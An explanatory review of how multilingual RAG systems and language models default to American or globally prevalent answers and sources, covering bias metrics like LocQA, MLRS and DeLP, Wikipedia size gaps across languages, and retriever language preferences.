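P_obs is the share of questions for which the model's response includes the American answer. P_exp is how often that answer is also correct in the countries where people speak the language. Subtracting P_exp from P_obs accounts for answers that are the same in both places. For example, the dataset gives 21 as the drinking age in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may be right about Indonesia.

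The second measure, regional bias, gives each country c a score within its language:

B_R(c) = P_obs(c) / P_exp(c)

P_obs(c) is country c's share of all matches between the model's answers and the correct local answers. P_exp(c) is its share in the dataset, where an answer common to several countries counts for each of them. A score above 1 means the model's answers overrepresent the country, and a score below 1 means they underrepresent it.

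### The same question from Bolivia, Mexico and Spain

Suppose people in La Paz, Mexico City and Madrid each ask in Spanish for their international phone code and the legal drinking age. The correct answers are below, with the American ones for comparison.

| | Bolivia | Mexico | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone code | +591 | +52 | +34 | +1 |
| Drinking age | 18 | 18 | 18 | 21 |

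A system given only the question's text cannot tell whether the user is in Mexico, Bolivia or Spain. If it defaults to Mexico, the most populous Spanish-speaking country, it gives the calling code as "+52", which is wrong for the users in Bolivia and Spain. It gives the drinking age as "18", which is right in all three countries. If it defaults to the United States, it answers "+1" and "21", which are wrong for all three users.

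If these were the only questions and the only Spanish-speaking countries, the answers "+52" and "18" would match Mexico twice, and Bolivia and Spain once each. Mexico would have half of the matches instead of the expected third, for a regional score of 1.5, and Bolivia and Spain would each score 0.75. Global bias would be zero, because neither answer is American. If the answers were "+1" and "21" instead, global bias would be 1, its maximum, and the regional score could not be calculated because there would be no matches.

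Emergency numbers are harder to interpret. Mexico and the United States both use 911, while Spain uses 112. When a model answers "911" in Spanish, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model defaulted to Mexico or the United States.

### What 32 models assumed

Mor-Lan and colleagues tested 32 models, all from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. The models received only the question, without search, so the results show the default a RAG system starts from when a language model rewrites the query or writes the answer. In languages other than English, 50% of responses included the American answer, against an expected 26%. Global bias averaged 0.24 and ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

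Many of these responses were at least partly correct. In 17.5% of all responses, the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one, as when a reply to a Korean question about phone codes listed Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. In another 8.7%, the model chose an answer that holds in the United States and in some of the countries where people speak the language, but not in others. Only 6.5% gave the American answer instead of the local one, as when a French question about the signing of the constitution got the reply "September 17, 1787". Replacing the local answer harms the user more than adding an American answer to a list, which is mostly clutter, but the global bias score counts both equally.

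A model can also lower its bias score by not answering. The judge found no recognisable answer in about 18% of responses, which would include any that only asked which country the user meant. A low bias score is therefore weak evidence that a model knows local facts. But the ranking of the models changed little when Mor-Lan and colleagues left these responses out.

They also compared raw models with versions trained to follow instructions, as chat assistants are. This training made answers favour the United States more in every model family and tended to narrow the differences between countries that share a language, probably because assistants list more answers. The more a model's lists grew, the more its global bias rose (correlation 0.95). Part of the rise comes from the measure itself, because the United States is one of the 20 Spanish-speaking countries in LocQA, so a complete and correct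 list in Spanish always includes the American answer.

In Spanish, the models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina and neglected Bolivia, Honduras, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In English, even Australia was under-represented. On average, a country with ten times as many speakers scored 0.19 higher. Population accounts for only 41% of the variation between countries, although Mor-Lan and colleagues call the models "demographic probability engines". For example, Spain is over-represented even though Mexico has more than twice as many people. The amount of text each country has put online may explain some of the rest, but the study did not measure it.

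### Clues to the user's country

Models make limited use of a question's language as a clue to which place is meant. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange", but when asked about pumpkins in Japan it correctly answered "green". *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) compared questions in a local language with English questions that began "I live in" and a country's name. For most of the seven models tested, naming the country in English raised accuracy by more than ten points. Some of that gain may come from the models' better English rather than the added country, since the English questions differed in both ways. Language also doesn't identify the country of a Kenyan or an Indian who searches in English, or of a Spanish speaker, who could be from any of 20 countries.

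A local word in the question is a stronger clue. When Veselovsky and colleagues put one word before each question, such as the name of a local dish, currency or city, most of the gap disappeared. But a model that reacts this strongly to one word will also react to a misleading one. For example, someone who mentions omakase, a Japanese style of dining, may be looking for a restaurant in Chicago.

Search products can also use the network address of the user's device. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the product may estimate an approximate location from this address, while sharing the device's own location is off by default. OpenAI warns that a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another place, can affect the estimate. Even a correct estimate gives only the device's location. A Bolivian nurse in Madrid who asks for the emergency number needs the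 Spanish one, but if she asks about her pension, she may mean either country.

Stored information about the user can clarify which place is meant or make the problem worse. If a user has told ChatGPT that they are vegan and live in San Francisco, it may add both facts to a search for nearby restaurants. Google may use a saved home or work address and past activity to estimate where a user is. These records can become outdated when the user moves.

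Often the clue is in an old conversation. In one LUCid example, a user asks which bank has the best interest rates, and the only hint that they are in India is an earlier chat about a panel of community leaders in Bengaluru. When Okite and colleagues gave the models the relevant conversation directly, 73% to 95% of the answers to location questions suited the right country. But a system first has to find that conversation, and a retriever that looks for similar text is unlikely to connect a panel discussion with a bank account. On the questions about age, religion and location, a standard retriever ranked the right conversation in its top five less than 1% of the time. The researchers chose clues that resembled the question as little as possible, so real histories should be easier to search.

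Models also draw conclusions from stereotyped cues. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated a user who said he was male and then talked about hobbies such as clothing design, and Gemma 2 came to treat him as a woman. They tested three small open models on age, gender, race and social class, so it remains unclear whether such cues override a stated country as easily.

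Asking the user which place they mean avoids this guesswork but adds a turn to the conversation. In Veselovsky and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of questions about likely cities and 32% of those about likely names when it had no cultural context, while most of the other models nearly always answered. Some newer retrieval systems use a planning step to infer the target culture before searching.

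### Language and network address tested separately

In most searches, the language of the question and the location of the connection indicate the same country, so it is hard to tell which one affects the answer. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, varied them independently in ChatGPT on 29 and 30 August 2026. He asked for accounting software for freelancers through connections in Germany, Norway, Turkey and Estonia, without logging in, so account history could not affect the answers. He ran each combination of language and connection six times. In the table, a local product is one from the country of the connection.

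| Connection | Language of the question | Runs with the most-named local product | Runs with any global product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | German | 6 | 0 |
| Berlin | English | 3 | 6 |
| Berlin | Turkish | 5 | – |
| Oslo | Norwegian | 6 | 0 |
| Oslo | English | 1 | 6 |
| Istanbul | Turkish | 6 | 0 |
| Istanbul | English | 0 | 6 |
| Tallinn | Estonian | 6 | 1 |
| Tallinn | Russian | 4 | 6 |
| Tallinn | English | 0 | 6 |

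The address mostly determined which country's products appeared. Questions in Turkish from Berlin usually brought up German products, described in Turkish, and questions in Russian from Tallinn brought up Estonian products and no Russian ones. This suits a migrant who needs software for the country they live in, but not one who runs a business in the country they came from.

The query language affected whether local products appeared at all. When asked in English from Istanbul or Tallinn, ChatGPT named only foreign products. Knowing the location was not enough, since two of the six English answers from Tallinn mentioned that the user was in Estonia and that its tax rules favoured local software, but then recommended five global products. The English query may have retrieved English pages about global products, or the model may have been more likely to name those products when writing the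 answer. Żatuchin could not tell which, because the answers had no citations.

The effect did not extend to project management software, where no local product appeared in any language. Żatuchin suggests that language matters more for products tied to national law, such as accounting software. This is only a guess, because the study covered just one category of each kind.

Rankfor.AI supplied the study's API budget and VPN connections. Żatuchin is chief executive of the company, which sells measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers and stands to gain if clients conclude they need measurements in several languages. He discloses this and has published the records of all the runs. The contrast between six runs out of six and none is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from one question to one product over two days. It also concerns shopping advice, and the pattern may differ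 for questions about laws or customs. There is some evidence that the language of a question also changes which health sources AI search products cite.

### Stereotyping and silent defaults

One objection to guessing people's culture from their language or address is that it treats them as typical members of a group. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested this with 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll about beliefs. They gave seven models a profile of each person, with details such as age, education and continent, and asked them to predict the person's answers. The profiles improved the average fit of five models' predictions. For those five, 55% to 83% of the predictions lay closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers did, against about 50% in a comparison between people. GPT-5.1 gained little accuracy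 from the profiles, and its rate was 81%.

When only a profile is available, the typical answer is often the best guess, so the result may reflect the limits of profiles more than a fault in the models. It is still a good reason not to infer someone's values from their country. Veselovsky and colleagues similarly found that models wrote more stereotyped stories when the prompt named a country.

Yet a system that infers nothing about the user still makes assumptions about them. In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), 12 of 21 participants noticed AI answer engines assuming a Western setting, for instance by treating a question about universal health care as one about the US government. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) found that GPT-4o's default answers suited Western and high-income users best, according to another model's ratings.

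For some questions, assuming the wrong country is dangerous. In a 2025 study, researchers at Wroclaw Medical University sent messages describing a growing risk of suicide to 29 chatbots. Of the 23 that recommended emergency care, 18 first gave phone numbers for another country, according to Scienceline. Most of the numbers were American. The university's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that only just over half of the chatbots gave the right number even after learning the user's location.

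The stereotyping objection is weak here, because an emergency number depends on where people are and not on their culture. Using an approximate location for such a question assumes less about the user than defaulting to the United States. The objection is much stronger for questions about religion, family or what to cook for a wedding, where neighbours may want different answers and a clarifying question is worth the delay. When a system has to guess, it can at least name the country in its answer, so that a reader in Madrid who is told "In Mexico, call 911" can spot the mistake.

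## Why a pooled collection favours globally prevalent sources

A system that has recognised that a question is about Ethiopia still needs a document about Ethiopia that ranks high enough to reach the generator. In a pooled corpus, that document competes with documents in every other language, most of them in English or a few other large languages.

### How unevenly text is spread over languages

Most research on multilingual RAG uses Wikipedia as the corpus. The table compares the English edition in December 2026 with four editions in low-resource languages, all from places that BLEnD covers. Active users are registered users who did something on the site in the past month. The figure 115 appears twice for Sundanese by coincidence.

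| Edition | Articles | Active users | English articles per local article |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,274,229 | 252,465 | – |
| Hausa (Northern Nigeria) | 122,404 | 273 | 59 |
| Sundanese (West Java) | 63,075 | 115 | 115 |
| Assamese (Assam) | 27,059 | 170 | 269 |
| Amharic (Ethiopia) | 15,753 | 71 | 462 |

Article counts can make a small edition look richer than it is. The edition in Waray, a Philippine language with about 3.6 million speakers, has 1.27 million articles, almost as many as Arabic, but only 80 active users. A program called Lsjbot generated most of the articles. The Hausa edition has nearly doubled since August 2025, when it had 65,572 articles. According to *African Language Wikipedias* (2025), short, unsourced articles are common in the Hausa edition, and so are articles copied from another language with English names left in. Hausa scored 1 on "depth", a rough measure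 of quality based largely on how much editing articles receive. Amharic, with about a quarter as many articles, scored 33.

Article counts also understate the lead of English, because retrievers usually search passages and a long article contains several. The copy of Wikipedia that Ranaldi and colleagues used had about 330 English entries for each Telugu one, while current article counts give a ratio of 55 to one. The figures come from different dates, but much of the difference is probably due to longer English articles.

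### Machine-translated articles in small editions

Some of the text in small Wikipedia editions comes from larger ones. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 articles for signs that a bot or Wikipedia's own translation tool had produced them. It flagged 13.3% overall but 41.5% in Swahili (44 of 106 articles), against 7% or less in most European languages. The check relied on the tool's tag and on usernames ending in "bot", so it would miss text translated elsewhere and pasted in, and it would flag translations that an editor had since rewritten. The 106 Swahili articles are a tiny part of an edition of about 140,000, and they cover only topics chosen for the study.

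Better translation software has helped the large Wikipedia editions most. In *The AI Democratization Paradox*, Zhu and Walker (2026) found that the number of translated articles rose by 139% after Google Translate became part of Wikipedia's translation tool in January 2019, with no loss of quality or readership. But the largest editions gained over ten times as much as the smallest, and the effect in sub-Saharan Africa was minimal. They attribute this to differences in resources, since an edition with few editors has few people to check and correct the drafts.

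English was the source of 68% of translations before the change and 81% after it. Translating an English article into Hausa gives Hausa readers another useful document, but the translation is unlikely to describe a Hausa custom that the English article leaves out.

Translations can also introduce errors. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors restricted some paid translators whose AI translations swapped sources or added unsourced sentences. Zhu and Walker measured the effect of an earlier tool over two years, so this report doesn't contradict their findings. Editors are less likely to catch such errors in an edition with 71 active users than in one with thousands.

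Even between large languages, much of the text has no counterpart. Zhu and Walker examined the most-read 5% of articles in each of the ten largest Wikipedia editions in 2024. About two-thirds of the popular Spanish and Portuguese articles also existed in English, so a system that searches only English Wikipedia cannot retrieve any version of the remaining third. Most of the other editions had only 5% to 13% of the popular English articles.

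### What encyclopedias leave out

A larger encyclopedia would still lack many of the answers that people want. Lee and colleagues point out that cultural knowledge is often procedural or experiential and circulates locally. They say encyclopedias poorly cover such things as informal norms and recent policy details. This kind of knowledge includes how much money to bring to a wedding and which papers a district office currently asks for.

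The gap is hard to close because Wikipedia requires articles to be based on published sources. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on writing Wikipedia articles automatically, notes that editors in lower-resourced languages, such as African ones, struggle partly because they lack suitable sources in those languages. A custom that everyone in a district knows is therefore hard to add to Wikipedia if nobody has published anything about it.

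### A worked example: 7 million documents against 60,000

A hypothetical example shows the effect of numbers alone. Suppose a pool contains 7 million English documents and 60,000 local ones, roughly the sizes of the English and Sundanese Wikipedias, and someone asks what children in West Java eat for lunch at school. The example covers only near misses, documents that resemble the question without answering it, such as a page on the history of school meals. Suppose their scores follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve) in both languages, so that the average English document matches the question no better than the average local one.

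Every document then has the same chance of reaching the top, and the local share of the top places is

60,000 / 7,060,000 ≈ 0.85%

A retriever that keeps 50 documents would keep 0.4 local ones on average, and it would keep none about 65% of the time. If a system passed only the top five to the generator, all five would be English about 96% of the time.

A larger collection also has a higher best score, for the same reason that the tallest person in a large city is usually taller than the tallest in a village. The best of N scores lies near the level z that only one document is expected to exceed:

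N · (1 − Φ(z)) = 1

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the mean, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. The solution is about 5.13 for the 7 million English documents and 4.15 for the 60,000 local ones. A local document therefore needs an advantage of about one standard deviation to compete with the best English near misses. If every local document had that advantage, for instance because it shared the question's language, about 18 of the top 50 would be local.

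The example leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- A document that answers the question should score well above the near misses. Numbers matter most when the local document is a partial match, for instance because it is short or uses different words.
- Most of the 7 million English documents have nothing to do with school lunches. The ratio within a topic can be very different from the overall ratio, and on some local subjects the small edition may even have more pages.
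- Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, and retrievers don't treat all languages alike.
- Some of the English documents are about Indonesia. The 0.85% is the share of documents in the local language, which is not the same as the share about the right place.

### Which languages fill the top 50

*Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured what a real retriever returns. Park and colleagues took 2,827 questions from MKQA, which translators made from English search queries, and searched Wikipedia in 13 languages with BGE-M3, a widely used multilingual embedding model. The table shows the results for seven of the languages, in percent. The first column of figures is calculated from the number of passages they report for each language.

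| Language of the question | Its share of all passages | Its share of the top 50 | English share of the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.0 | 44.1 | 44.1 |
| Japanese | 20.5 | 22.6 | 24.6 |
| German | 10.6 | 15.1 | 32.5 |
| Chinese | 8.4 | 23.2 | 24.7 |
| Thai | 2.8 | 3.1 | 32.4 |
| Arabic | 2.5 | 15.3 | 24.9 |
| Korean | 1.2 | 17.4 | 23.1 |

English was the most common language in the search results for each of the 13 question languages. Park and colleagues call this exposure bias, the tendency of a search to return documents in the most prevalent languages whatever the language of the question.

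The number of passages in each language explains only part of the imbalance. The pool has slightly more Japanese passages than English ones, though they are much shorter, but Japanese passages made up only 1.4% of the results for English questions. Korean passages appeared in the results for Korean questions at about 14 times their share of the pool, an advantage that the worked example leaves out. Thai passages had almost no such advantage, although there are more than twice as many of them as Korean ones. A system built on this retriever would show a Thai user about ten English passages for each Thai one.

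The questions are another reason for the English lead. They came from people searching in English, so they tend to be about topics English Wikipedia covers well.

### Where the marked answers are

To measure this second influence, Park and colleagues looked for the gold passages, which a dataset marks as containing the correct answer. Their questions also appear in KILT, which records the English Wikipedia page that supports each answer. They followed Wikipedia's links between languages to see whether each edition had its own version of that page. The result, which they call gold availability, was 73.29% for English and between 0.51% (Thai) and 1.40% (Japanese) for the six other languages they report.

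They then compared the original-language questions with their English translations. Recall@50 is the percentage of questions with a gold passage in the top 50. The accuracy figures are for Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025, and measure how many of the three-character sequences in the correct answer also appear in the model's answer.

| Language | Gold availability | Recall@50, original | Recall@50, English | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, English |
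|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.58 | 13.36 | 23.57 | 47.79 | 55.14 |
| German | 1.18 | 21.62 | 26.40 | 63.81 | 60.72 |
| Japanese | 1.40 | 16.84 | 25.83 | 46.60 | 59.29 |
| Korean | 0.83 | 15.62 | 24.81 | 40.14 | 54.57 |
| Thai | 0.51 | 21.90 | 27.55 | 40.73 | 60.46 |
| Chinese | 0.78 | 16.47 | 26.53 | 37.52 | 59.53 |

Translation into English improved recall in all six languages and accuracy in all but German. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, both from 2025, improved in all six. Park and colleagues conclude that English searches do well because the evidence is in English, and that earlier studies mistook this for a preference for English in the models. They then use a regression to separate the effect of the evidence's language from the models' preference.

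The recall figures support that explanation better than the accuracy figures do. Thai accuracy rose by almost 20 points, but recall rose by less than six, so finding the gold passage more often can account for only part of the gain. The English questions may have brought up other useful pages not marked as gold. The model may also be better at answering questions in English.

The skew comes partly from the labels. KILT's gold pages are English Wikipedia pages, and a page in another language counts only if Wikipedia links it to one of them. A German article that gives the answer under a different heading is not counted. Park and colleagues acknowledge that low availability doesn't make a question unanswerable, and they show that retrieval still helps. With documents from the pool, Qwen3-235B's accuracy in Korean rose from 27.54% to 42.29%.

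The exact percentages may also be unreliable. Park and colleagues count each question 13 times, once per language, and all 13 versions share the same gold pages, so the number of questions with a gold page in a given Wikipedia edition should be a multiple of 13. None of the seven numbers they report is. It would also be surprising if German Wikipedia, which has more than 3 million articles, had no page on the subject of 99% of these questions.

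The test's labels can favour an American reading. In one example, the labelled correct answers to "who is the president during the korean war" are Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower. A system that had added Korean names and titles to the search answered "Syngman Rhee", who was president of South Korea at the time. The test counts this as wrong, although a user in Seoul may well have meant Rhee.

Gold availability depends on the questions as well as the corpus, and other questions would give the opposite result. Chen and colleagues found direct English evidence for fewer than 5% of the non-English questions in MSQA, and some CUS-QA questions come from pages that have no English version. The 73% is therefore a poor estimate of how often English Wikipedia can answer the questions people in Thailand ask.

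Park and colleagues also looked at questions tied to a place. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each question with the language of its main place or culture, such as Chinese for one about Hong Kong's return to China. The share of these questions with a gold page in the matching edition was 6.67% for Chinese, 12.5% for Korean, 21.43% for Arabic and 25% for Russian. These rates are well above the 0.5% to 1.4% for all questions, as one would expect if local editions cover local subjects better. But the percentages equal simple fractions, such as one in 15 for Chinese and one in eight for Korean, so each may be based on a handful of questions.

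### Collections made for cultural knowledge

Like general encyclopedias, some collections made for cultural questions favour globally prevalent cultures. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues combined four datasets about cultures into one knowledge base and checked which countries the entries described. In two of the datasets, CultureAtlas and CultureBank, about 19% and 25% of the entries, respectively, concern the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population.

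American entries do little harm to a search that names Ethiopia, because few of them will match. Gaps in the collection do more harm. For the question about Ethiopia's most popular team, no retrieved text mentioned the Ethiopian Coffee club. In one set-up, the only text that passed a relevance check covered Ethiopian sport in general. Some versions of the system still chose the right option, possibly because that text steered the model away from teams in other countries.

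### Missing, unindexed or outnumbered

When a system answers without a local document, there are three possible reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

The document a user needs may not exist. No retriever can find a wedding custom that nobody has written down, however large the index. Somebody has to record it first, as Myung and colleagues did for BLEnD. Until then, the best a system can do is tell the user that it found nothing about their area. Translating more English articles into the local language can hide this gap, because the search then returns local-language documents that contain no local facts.

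The needed document may exist but be missing from the corpus, as with the web pages about Ethiopian Coffee. To reach such documents, Lee and colleagues suggest supplementing Wikipedia with official portals, local news and community sites. The choice of sources matters because more English pages would mostly add related documents that don't answer the question.

Finally, the document may be in the corpus but outnumbered. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about jesa, the Korean rite for honouring ancestors, in which participants bow twice. A search of their pooled corpus returned pages that mentioned jesa only in passing, along with others on first-birthday parties, Confucianism and the autumn festival Chuseok. A Korean page in the same pool explained the bows, and their system found it after choosing which languages to search. That system can also reword the question, so the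 choice of languages may not fully explain the result. The competing pages were mostly about Korean culture too, so a local document can be outranked by general pages about its own country as well as by foreign ones.

When local documents are outnumbered, a system can correct for this in the ranking by searching them separately, reserving some places for them in the results, or giving them extra weight. Searching only the local documents is riskier, since restricting a search to the local Wikipedia can lower accuracy.

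Developers can often tell the three cases apart by running the same question over the local documents alone. If this finds a good page that the pooled search missed, the page was outnumbered. If it doesn't, a search of local websites, ideally by someone who knows the language, can show whether the answer exists online. A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the retriever may handle the local language badly or the page may use different words from the question.

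## How retrievers and rerankers choose between languages

A language's share of the pool explains only part of what a search returns. Searches returned Korean passages far more often than their share would suggest, but this was not true of Thai passages. The rest depends on how the retriever and the reranker score each text, and both can score a passage differently from its exact translation.

### How language gets into an embedding

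Developers usually start from a language model that has read text in many languages. They then train it on pairs consisting of a question and a passage that answers it, shown together with passages that don't. Training reduces this loss:

L = −s(q, d⁺) + log Σ exp(s(q, d))

Here s is the similarity score, q is the question, d⁺ is the right passage, and the sum covers all the passages shown with the question. The loss is small when the right passage scores well above the others. Training with this loss is called contrastive training.

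The formula doesn't refer to language, but the choice of training pairs can teach the model to prefer one. If the right passage is always in the question's language and many wrong ones are not, the model can reduce its loss by favouring texts in that language. In *MLAIRE*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) note that the widely used multilingual-E5 models learned from pairs within one language, whereas Qwen3-Embedding, a newer family from Alibaba, also learned from pairs that cross languages. They suggest that this is why E5 favours the question's language much more than Qwen3-Embedding does, but the two families also differ in size and design.

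Contrastive training can also weaken the influence of language. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) found that XLM-R, a multilingual model, mostly retrieved documents in the question's language before such training and spread its results much more evenly across languages afterward. Multilingual-E5 remained almost as skewed as BM25, an older method that scores documents by the words they share with the question.

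The effect can be pictured as an offset, a fixed shift that each language adds to its embeddings. Suppose an embedding has three entries, for school meals, history and language, and the language entry is 1 for English and −1 for Korean. An English question about school meals is (2, 0, 1). A Korean passage that answers it is (2, 0, −1), and an English passage on the history of school meals is (1, 1, 1). The cosine similarity with the question is 0.60 for the Korean passage and 0.77 for the English one, so the retriever ranks the English passage higher even though it doesn't answer the question.

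Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, estimated this offset for real models. They took 533,000 English passages with machine translations and averaged the difference between the two embeddings:

V = average of (z_translation − z_English)

They then subtracted V, or a fraction of it, from every stored embedding in that language. In the made-up example, V is (0, 0, −2), and subtracting it raises the Korean passage's score to 1.

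The correction helped multilingual-E5-large much more than BGE-M3, the retriever used in most of the studies below. In one test with Chinese questions and passages in 14 languages, it raised the share of relevant passages in other languages that reached the top 20 from 20% to 80% for E5, but only from 81.3% to 81.8% for BGE-M3. A fixed offset therefore explains the bias in E5 well but explains little about BGE-M3.

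### MLRS: translating the documents and ranking them again

Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, measured preference by changing a document's language and checking whether its rank improved. Their measure, MultiLingualRankShift (MLRS), works as follows:

1. Retrieve 50 documents for a question from a pooled corpus and note each one's rank.
2. Translate the documents that are not in the target language into that language.
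3. Rank the translated documents again for the same question.
4. Add up the improvements in rank, counting any drop as zero, and divide by the largest improvement possible.

For one question, the score is

MLRS = 100 · Σ max(r_before − r_after, 0) / Σ (r_before − 1)

and the final figure is the average over all questions. In one of Park and Lee's examples, a Korean question asks when slavery ended in the British Caribbean. The English passage with the answer was ranked 34th, and its Korean translation came second. Bad translations can have the same effect. For a Korean question about basketball free throws, a Japanese passage about baseball turned into the phrase "Changing the line-up" repeated over and over, and its rank rose from 31st to fifth.

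Park and Lee used 2,827 questions from MKQA, with BGE-M3 as the retriever. When BGE-M3 also reranked the results, English documents scored 56.0 for English questions. For Korean questions, English documents scored 43.5 and Korean documents 41.2. For French questions, English documents scored 47.2, again higher than documents in French. Park and Lee concluded that retrievers rank documents higher when they are in the question's language or a high-resource language, above all English.

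However, MLRS has a flaw that makes these scores hard to interpret. Suppose a search for a Korean question returns an English document, then a Korean one, then a Japanese one. Step 2 translates the English and Japanese documents, and step 3 ranks only those two. Even if translation doesn't change their order, the Japanese document moves from third to second because the Korean document is no longer in the list, and the score is 50 out of 100.

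The more documents are already in the target language, the shorter the second list and the higher the score. If p is their share of the 50 and the second ranking is completely random, the expected score is about

100 · (1 + p + p²) / 3

The table compares this formula with the published BGE-M3 scores, using the shares that Park, Lee and two co-authors later reported for the same questions.

| Question language | Document language | Share of the top 50 (%) | Score from a random order | Published MLRS |
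|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 44.1 | 54.5 | 56.0 |
| French | English | 29.9 | 46.3 | 47.2 |
| Korean | Korean | 17.4 | 40.1 | 41.2 |
| Thai | Thai | 3.1 | 34.4 | 34.5 |
| English | Korean | 1.6 | 33.9 | 33.0 |

Ordering the documents at random reproduces these scores to within two points. MLRS therefore seems to measure mainly how many documents in each language the search had already returned, and very little of how translation affects their ranks. Park and Lee present a correlation of 0.986 between a language's MLRS and its average share of the retrieved documents as proof that the measure works, but the correlation is equally consistent with MLRS mainly measuring that share.

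The scores also change with the set-up. Park and Lee repeated the test on 100 questions with better translations and only the top ten documents. For Korean questions, Korean documents now scored 4.6 points higher than English ones, whereas English documents had scored 2.3 points higher in the original test.

### Is there a preference for English?

In January 2026, Park and Lee and their co-authors revised the original conclusion, attributing most of the apparent preference for English to where the gold passages are. To remove such influences, Park and colleagues predict each MLRS score from features of the language pair and keep what the prediction leaves unexplained. The result is DeLP, for "debiased language preference":

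DeLP = s − φ·β + μ

Here s is the MLRS score for a question language and a document language, and μ is the average score, added back to keep the scale familiar. The list φ contains a constant and six features:

- exposure, the document language's share of the top 50
- gold availability, the share of questions with a gold passage in that language
- topic locality, the share of questions about places where people speak it
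- the size of the collection in that language
- the typical length of its passages
- a marker that is 1 when question and document share a language and 0 otherwise

The first five enter as logarithms. The weights β come from ridge regression, which minimises

Σ (s − φ·β)² + λ‖β‖²

The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The table gives the scores before and after the correction, averaged over three rerankers.

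| Question language | Own language, before | English, before | Own language, after | English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.8 | – | 50.1 | – |
| Chinese | 45.8 | 45.4 | 50.6 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 45.5 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 38.7 |
| Portuguese | 39.8 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 40.6 |
| Korean | 42.2 | 44.4 | 43.4 | 37.7 |
| French | 43.7 | 47.8 | 40.1 | 41.2 |
| Italian | 41.7 | 47.3 | 39.1 | 40.6 |
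| Spanish | 41.3 | 47.4 | 38.2 | 40.7 |

Park and colleagues conclude that the preference for English "largely disappears" and that retrievers fundamentally favour the question's own language. The table roughly supports the first claim. For questions in other languages, the average score of English documents fell from 46.4 to 39.7 after the correction. But English documents still score higher than those in the question's own language for French, Italian and Spanish questions, and Japanese documents narrowly rank first for Korean questions. The question's own language ranks first for four of the eight languages, up from three before the correction.

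The same-language preference also depends on how Park and colleagues fitted the regression. Corrected scores for same-language documents average 44.6, exactly as before the correction. An ordinary regression over all the pairs would have lowered that average to the overall mean of 38.3, because φ includes a same-language marker that would absorb these documents' average advantage. Either the penalty shrank the marker's weight to almost nothing, or the regression covered only pairs of different languages, where the marker is always 0. Park and colleagues report neither λ nor the pairs they fitted. Either way, the correction left the average same-language advantage unchanged, so the advantage cannot count as something the correction uncovered.

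The fall in the English scores raises similar doubts. Gold availability is so much higher for English than for the other languages that it is almost a label for English, so the regression cannot distinguish a real preference for English from an abundance of English evidence. Exposure is a problem too, because a retriever that favours English returns more English documents. Subtracting the effect of exposure therefore removes the preference that DeLP is meant to measure.

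Oddly, the correction also raised the score for Chinese documents on questions in other languages from 34.5, among the lowest, to 40.8, above English. Park and colleagues attribute the strong Chinese scores to the large amount of Chinese in the models' training data. But the score for Japanese documents rose almost as much, from 35.3 to 40.7. Chinese and Japanese passages have the fewest characters in the collection, so the passage-length feature may explain both increases.

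Park and colleagues check the correction in two ways. First, the correlation between the scores and exposure fell from over 0.99 to about 0.14 after the correction. This is weak support, because regression reduces correlation with the features it uses. Second, they moved the gold answers step by step from Korean to English documents, which should leave a true measure of preference unchanged. MLRS varied by 10.35 points and DeLP by 9.56, so the correction reduced the variation by only 7.6%.

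### Giving every language the same supply

A more direct test is to give the retriever the same passage in every language and see which version it scores highest. MLAIRE (Jang and colleagues, May 2026) tested 33 retrievers this way, using existing sets of translated passages. In XQuAD, every passage exists in 12 languages, so a retriever that ignored language would rank the version in the question's language first about 8% of the time. In Belebele, which has 122 languages, it would do so less than 1% of the time. The table also shows how often the version in the question's language reaches the top 20 in MLQA, a harder set with more passages in each language. All figures are percentages.

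| Retriever | Own language first, XQuAD | Own language first, Belebele | Own language in the top 20, MLQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-E5-large | 99.9 | 62.8 | 85.2 |
| BM25 | 98.8 | 89.8 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 76.5 | 73.2 | 80.9 |
| BGE-M3 | 64.4 | 39.3 | 72.5 |
| Multilingual MiniLM | 23.5 | 11.6 | 46.7 |

All five favour the question's language far more than would be expected by chance, but the strength of the preference varies widely. This supports the second half of Park and colleagues' conclusion better than their regression does. The results also add to the doubts about MLRS. A measure of preference should separate two models that differ as much as BGE-M3 and MiniLM, but Park and Lee used both for the second ranking and got almost the same scores, for example 41.2 and 43.0 for Korean documents and Korean questions.

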